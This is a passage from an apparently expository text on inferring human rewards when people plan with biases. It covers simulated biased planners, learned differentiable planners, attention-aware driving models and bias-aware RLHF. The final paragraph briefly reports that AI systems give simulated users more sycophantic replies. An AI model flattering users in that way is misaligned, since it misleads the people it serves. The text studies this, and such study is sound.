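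The bridge that never fails would expose the mistake, because crossing it involves no ice. According to the flexible model, the bridge is worth 1 to her, the same as turning back. If someone she trusts convinces her that the bridge is safe, the model predicts that she will use it on half her visits, but she will actually use it on 73 per cent.

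## Simulated people with known biases: the right family, the wrong one and none

A reward inferred from a real person is hard to check because nobody knows for certain what the person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) avoided this problem in *Human irrationality* by simulating people whose rewards and biases they chose.

They start from the calculation that a perfect planner repeats until the values stop changing:

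$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

This is the Bellman update. It resembles the soft Bellman equation, but with a true maximum, so this planner always takes the best action. Changing one part of the update at a time produces eight biases, each with one number for its strength:

| Bias | What changes in the update |
|---|---|
| Noisy (Boltzmann) choice | A softer operation replaces the maximum, and $\beta$ sets how consistent the choices are |
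| Illusion of control | She raises each probability to the power $n$ and rescales, so a large $n$ makes the likeliest result seem certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | She multiplies each probability by $e^{\omega \times \text{value of the result}}$ and rescales |
| Prospect bias | She feels gains and losses on a logarithmic scale, with losses multiplied by $c$ |
| Extremal | She cares about the best moment, not the total |
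| Myopic discounting | Her discount factor is too low |
| Myopic planning | She looks only $h$ steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | She gives extra weight to immediate rewards, to a degree set by $k$ |

Only the illusion of control and optimism are false beliefs about how the world works.

The main tests used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with 10 states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The analyst saw 3, 15 or 30 consecutive choices and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Chan and colleagues scored the result by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the analyst assigned to the true reward function, averaged over many trials. An analyst who ignored the choices would score $\log 64$, about 4.16, and one who was certain of the true reward function would score 0.

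### How optimism can reveal a preference

The lake walker shows how a bias can help. Suppose the ice holds half the time, turning back is worth 1, falling in is worth 0, and the far side is worth 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8. She always takes the option that looks best to her. If her beliefs are accurate, crossing is worth at most 0.9, so she turns back in all three cases and the analyst learns nothing. An optimist with $\omega = 1$ sees the ice differently:

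| Value of the far side | Value of crossing, accurate beliefs | Optimist's believed chance that the ice holds | Value of crossing to the optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 77% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 82% | 1.23 |
| 1.8 | 0.90 | 86% | 1.54 |

She turns back in the first case and crosses in the other two, so an analyst who knows about her optimism can tell 1.2 from the higher values. Optimism can also hide a preference. The optimist would cross whether the far side were worth 1.8 or 2.4, while a walker with accurate beliefs would cross only for 2.4.

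In the random worlds, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which 30 biased choices revealed more about a person's values than 30 choices by a perfect planner, if the analyst knew the bias and its strength. Optimism with $\omega = 3.16$ did best, followed by the illusion of control with $n = 0.1$ and noisy choice with $\beta = 10$. The name "illusion of control" is misleading at $n = 0.1$, because someone with that bias treats a 90 per cent chance as 55 per cent and so thinks the world is more random than it is.

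This comparison favors the biases in two ways. Chan and colleagues set each bias to the strength at which it was most informative. They also compared it with someone who never chooses at random, who can reveal less than a person whose only flaw is noise. Only the two false beliefs were more informative than noisy choice, which inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes.

A simulated driving task gave a similar result for short-sightedness. A driver wants to merge between two slower cars, and the analyst wants to know which of four weights she puts on speed. Before watching her, the analyst's log loss is $\log 4$, or 1.386. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges whatever the weight, so watching her lowers the loss by 0.004. A driver who plans three steps ahead merges if she cares little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if she cares a lot. Watching her lowers the loss by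 0.696, about as much as narrowing four possibilities to two. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though they have not tried it.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

These gains disappear if the analyst has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues had the analyst apply the standard assumption, noisy choice with $\beta = 10$ and no other bias, to people with the other biases. The harm was much larger than any difference between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the analyst did worse than by ignoring the behaviour.

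For example, suppose the far side is really worth 1.5 to the optimistic walker, and an analyst who assumes her beliefs are accurate and $\beta = 10$ watches her cross ten times. Under that model, each crossing is 3.5 times as likely if the far side is worth 1.8 as if it is worth 1.5. After ten crossings, the probability the analyst gives to the true value has fallen from one in three to about one in 300,000.

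Getting the strength of the bias wrong did less damage. In many cases, an analyst who assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noise. For the walker, any assumed $\omega$ between 0.47 and 1.34 leads to the same correct conclusion, that the far side is worth 1.5 or 1.8. Even an analyst who confused the two kinds of myopia, mistaking a fixed number of steps of lookahead for a low discount factor or the reverse, could do better than one who assumed noise. A rough version of the right mistake may therefore be enough for a belief family to be useful, though this is less reassuring if nobody has thought to include that kind of mistake.

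Log loss penalises confident errors heavily, so it also makes wrong models look especially bad. An analyst who gives the truth a probability of one half in half of the trials and one in 3,000 in the rest scores 4.35. That is worse than ignoring the behaviour, though a helper might still prefer that analyst's advice to none.

### A planner that a program can learn

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases without assuming a family of them. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early but misses the deadline because she wrongly expected the work to take two weeks. An analyst whose family of biases contains only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

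In place of the family, they used a value iteration network, a type of differentiable planner. This is a neural network that takes a map of walls and rewards and produces a policy. On a grid, the value of a square depends only on nearby squares, so the network can compute the sum in the Bellman update by applying one small table of weights at every square. It then takes the maximum over actions and repeats the process ten times. The weights would be the real transition probabilities in ordinary planning, but here training adjusts them, so the network can learn to imitate someone's false beliefs or other habits.

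A program can train this network in two directions. It can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the weights until the network reproduces the person's behaviour, or hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards. Shah and colleagues built two algorithms from these steps:

- Algorithm 1 has 7,000 tasks with known rewards, from which it learns how the person plans. It then infers the rewards in 1,000 further tasks.
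- Algorithm 2 has 8,000 tasks and no known rewards. It first trains the network on 7,000 simulated tasks to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the weights and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Both algorithms assume she plans the same way in every task. Algorithm 2 also assumes she plans fairly well, which rules out the sign-reversed explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

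The tasks were random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Besides a perfect planner, the simulated people included naive and sophisticated planners like Alice and Beth, a myopic planner, an overconfident one who thinks the likeliest result of a move is even likelier than it is, and an underconfident one who makes the opposite mistake. Each also had a noisy version. The table shows how much of the highest possible reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, in per cent:

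| Simulated person | Network, assuming perfect planning | Network, assuming noisy planning | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner, assuming no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
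| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| Noisy, no other bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Average | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

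On average, learning how the person plans beat both fixed assumptions, but much of the advantage came from learning whether she was noisy. For the six people without noise, assuming perfect planning averaged 86.6 per cent, the same as Algorithm 1. An analyst who chose between the two fixed assumptions knowing only who was noisy would have averaged 85.7 per cent over all twelve, close to Algorithm 2's 86.4. Learning the bias itself helped most clearly with the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated planners, for whom Algorithm 1 recovered nearly everything and the better fixed assumption recovered about three quarters.

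### Why assuming perfection sometimes won

For the overconfident planner without noise, assuming perfect planning scored 87.5 per cent, five points ahead of Algorithm 1 and ahead of Algorithm 2 by less than the margin of error. Shah and colleagues suggest that this happened because the task left room for error. A planner who knows the best square can go there and stay. If a biased person eventually reaches that square, an analyst who takes her behaviour at face value will find it too, and misjudging the other six squares will lower the score only a little.

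This helps reconcile the two experiments. Chan and colleagues' analyst had to identify the whole reward function, while Shah and colleagues' analyst mostly needed its highest point, so a wrong model can fail the first test badly and still do well on the second. If a wall cut off the best square, a helper who knew only the highest point could not choose between two lesser squares.

The network itself lowered the scores. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner, the score for the perfect planner rose to 98.1 per cent, against 86.9 for Algorithm 1 and 88.5 for Algorithm 2. Even for the overconfident and underconfident planners, whose beliefs were false, exact planning that wrongly assumed no bias scored over 97 per cent, more than either learning method. Chan and colleagues cite the network's loss of precision as the reason for their own design, in which the analyst calculates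 exactly and varies only the assumption about the person.

Removing the first stage of Algorithm 2, in which the network learns to imitate a perfect planner, reduced its average score from 86.4 to 2.6 per cent. Yet on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, the algorithm predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's actions without this stage and 64 per cent with it. The exact planner predicted only 26 per cent, although its inferred rewards were the best. Choosing the method with the best predictions would therefore have selected one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. The prediction percentages are hard to interpret, though, because several actions are often equally good.

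### The price of each approach

The main drawback of using a family of biases is the assumptions the analyst has to make. In Chan and colleagues' tests, 30 choices by one person were enough to learn something about her reward, but the analyst already knew the form of her bias and that her reward was one of 64 candidates. Learning the bias takes far more data. Shah and colleagues used 8,000 complete policies, each covering at least 98 open squares, and their analyst allowed any reward on any square. They also had to either start from known rewards, as in the Lunar Lander study, or assume that the person plans nearly perfectly.

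Schwarzer and colleagues' method infers rewards without learning a planner, and it makes better use of the same kind of data. They reran the grid experiment 30 times, using 5,000 tasks with known rewards for training and 2,000 for checking. Their method matched or beat Algorithm 1 for all twelve simulated people. They think it did better because it avoids the errors of a learned planner. But a helper could not use it to find out which belief to correct.

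They also measured how performance depends on the amount of data, using a simulated robot arm. The demonstrations were deliberately perverse, with the arm circling a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its goal. A score of 1 means being at the goal throughout, and 0 means staying on average as far away as at the start:

| Task | 80 training tasks, 100 reward labels each | 1,280 training tasks, 10,000 labels each | True reward known |
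|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Picking up an object and placing it | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

A researcher can generate millions of reward labels automatically for a simulated arm, but each label for a person requires someone to know what she wanted.

### Beyond one bias on a grid

Most of the simulated people have a single bias, sometimes with added noise, and keep it in every task. Shah and colleagues concede that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. Their algorithms also received each simulated person's complete policy, including what she would do on squares she might never visit, although the researchers say the method could be adapted to recorded paths. Neither study involved human participants.

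*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) moved from grids to traffic and used a small family of beliefs. Its simulated drivers plan as though objects they have not noticed do not exist. They tend to notice what matters for the route, but three weights make them more or less likely to notice ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 drives by each of 1,000 drivers, the method recovered the weights for ice and cones well and the weight for parked cars poorly. Drivers lose 100 points for hitting a parked car and only 10 for hitting a cone, so they notice parked cars almost regardless of their bias.

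Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a wrong reward could imitate this bias. They fitted a model of a fully attentive driver to 100 drives by someone who tends to overlook ice. The model had adjustable noise and discounting, and could include a bonus for driving on ice. The fitted driver was erratic and mostly used the first of two icy patches, while the original used both about equally. An analyst would have noticed this mismatch, unlike in the lake example, where an invented love of ice reproduced the walker's choices perfectly.

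The method also recovered attention weights for 215 simulated drivers, with 12 minutes of driving each, in ten scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. The surrounding cars followed paths that real vehicles had taken, but a program drove the car under study. The rewards were known in advance, and Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to training language models. Horter and colleagues took questions that tend to produce 29 kinds of error, such as relying too heavily on the first number mentioned, and constructed preference labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Standard training uses the same $\beta$ for every label, where a lower $\beta$ means that labels are assumed to be noisier. Changing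 this shared value cannot help, because the fitted reward is higher for the biased answer by $\log 3/\beta$, which is positive for every $\beta$. Horter and colleagues therefore asked a second language model how likely each label was to reflect a bias, and gave a lower $\beta$ to the labels it rated as likely to be biased. The correct answer gets the higher reward once each biased label counts for less than a third as much as a correct one.

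The resulting model answered 67.6 per cent of 2,900 test questions correctly, compared with 1.8 per cent after standard training on the same labels and 42.4 per cent before any training on them. The gain depended on whether the second model could recognise the bias. Scores were more than 80 points higher than after standard training for the 21 kinds of error that it identified with over 85 per cent accuracy, but at most one point higher for the four that it identified less than 55 per cent of the time. The method also needed some examples with known answers. The researchers used 20 for each kind of error to find where the second model's judgements were systematically backwards, and reversed them.

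A formula, rather than people, produced those labels. Language models can simulate users more flexibly, but they may not make the mistakes people make. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares real and simulated users and finds that AI systems also respond to them differently. After adjustment for the system and the topic, replies to simulated users scored 0.41 higher for sycophancy, 0.85 higher for specificity and 1.25 higher for expressing opinions, partly because simulated users write differently from real ones. Researchers who test a bias correction only on simulated users could therefore misrepresent both the evaluators' mistakes and the behaviour being evaluated.
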